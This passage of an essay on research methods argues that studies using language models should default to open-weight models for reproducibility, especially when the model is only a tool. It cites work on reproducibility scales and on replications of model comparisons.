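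Quality is a weaker reason to use a commercial model, because the difference in quality depends on the task. Wolfrath and colleagues acknowledge that commercial models attract researchers with their performance and convenient tools, and they used GPT-4o in their own study. But they also cite work in which open-weight models were competitive at summarising medical evidence, supporting clinical decisions and extracting findings from radiology reports. A researcher who says that open models are not good enough should test one on a sample of the task and report the difference.

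Baltes and colleagues, like Siddiq and colleagues, recommend as a compromise that a study of a closed model also include an open one. The open model stays available, but its results cannot confirm the closed model's score. Angermeir and colleagues reran five studies, four of which had compared several models. They could not reproduce three of those four, but five studies are too few to show whether such comparisons help.

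A single standard for studies of open and closed models can also be unfair. On the reproducibility scale of 0 to 3 proposed by Siddiq and colleagues, a study reaches level 2 only if every component has a fixed version, a permanent location and a licence that allows reuse. No study of a closed-weight model can reach that level, however carefully its authors document it. In the same paper, Siddiq and colleagues suggest separate requirements for open and closed models, which is more sensible.

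Researchers have the strongest reason to use an open model when the model is only a tool for studying something else. The contract-law researcher has to use a particular commercial model to find out how well it answers legal questions. But any sufficiently accurate model could sort 10,000 contracts by type so that the researcher can study them, and the default should be one that others can download. Researchers who use a closed model for such a task should explain why and report the accuracy of the best open model they tried.
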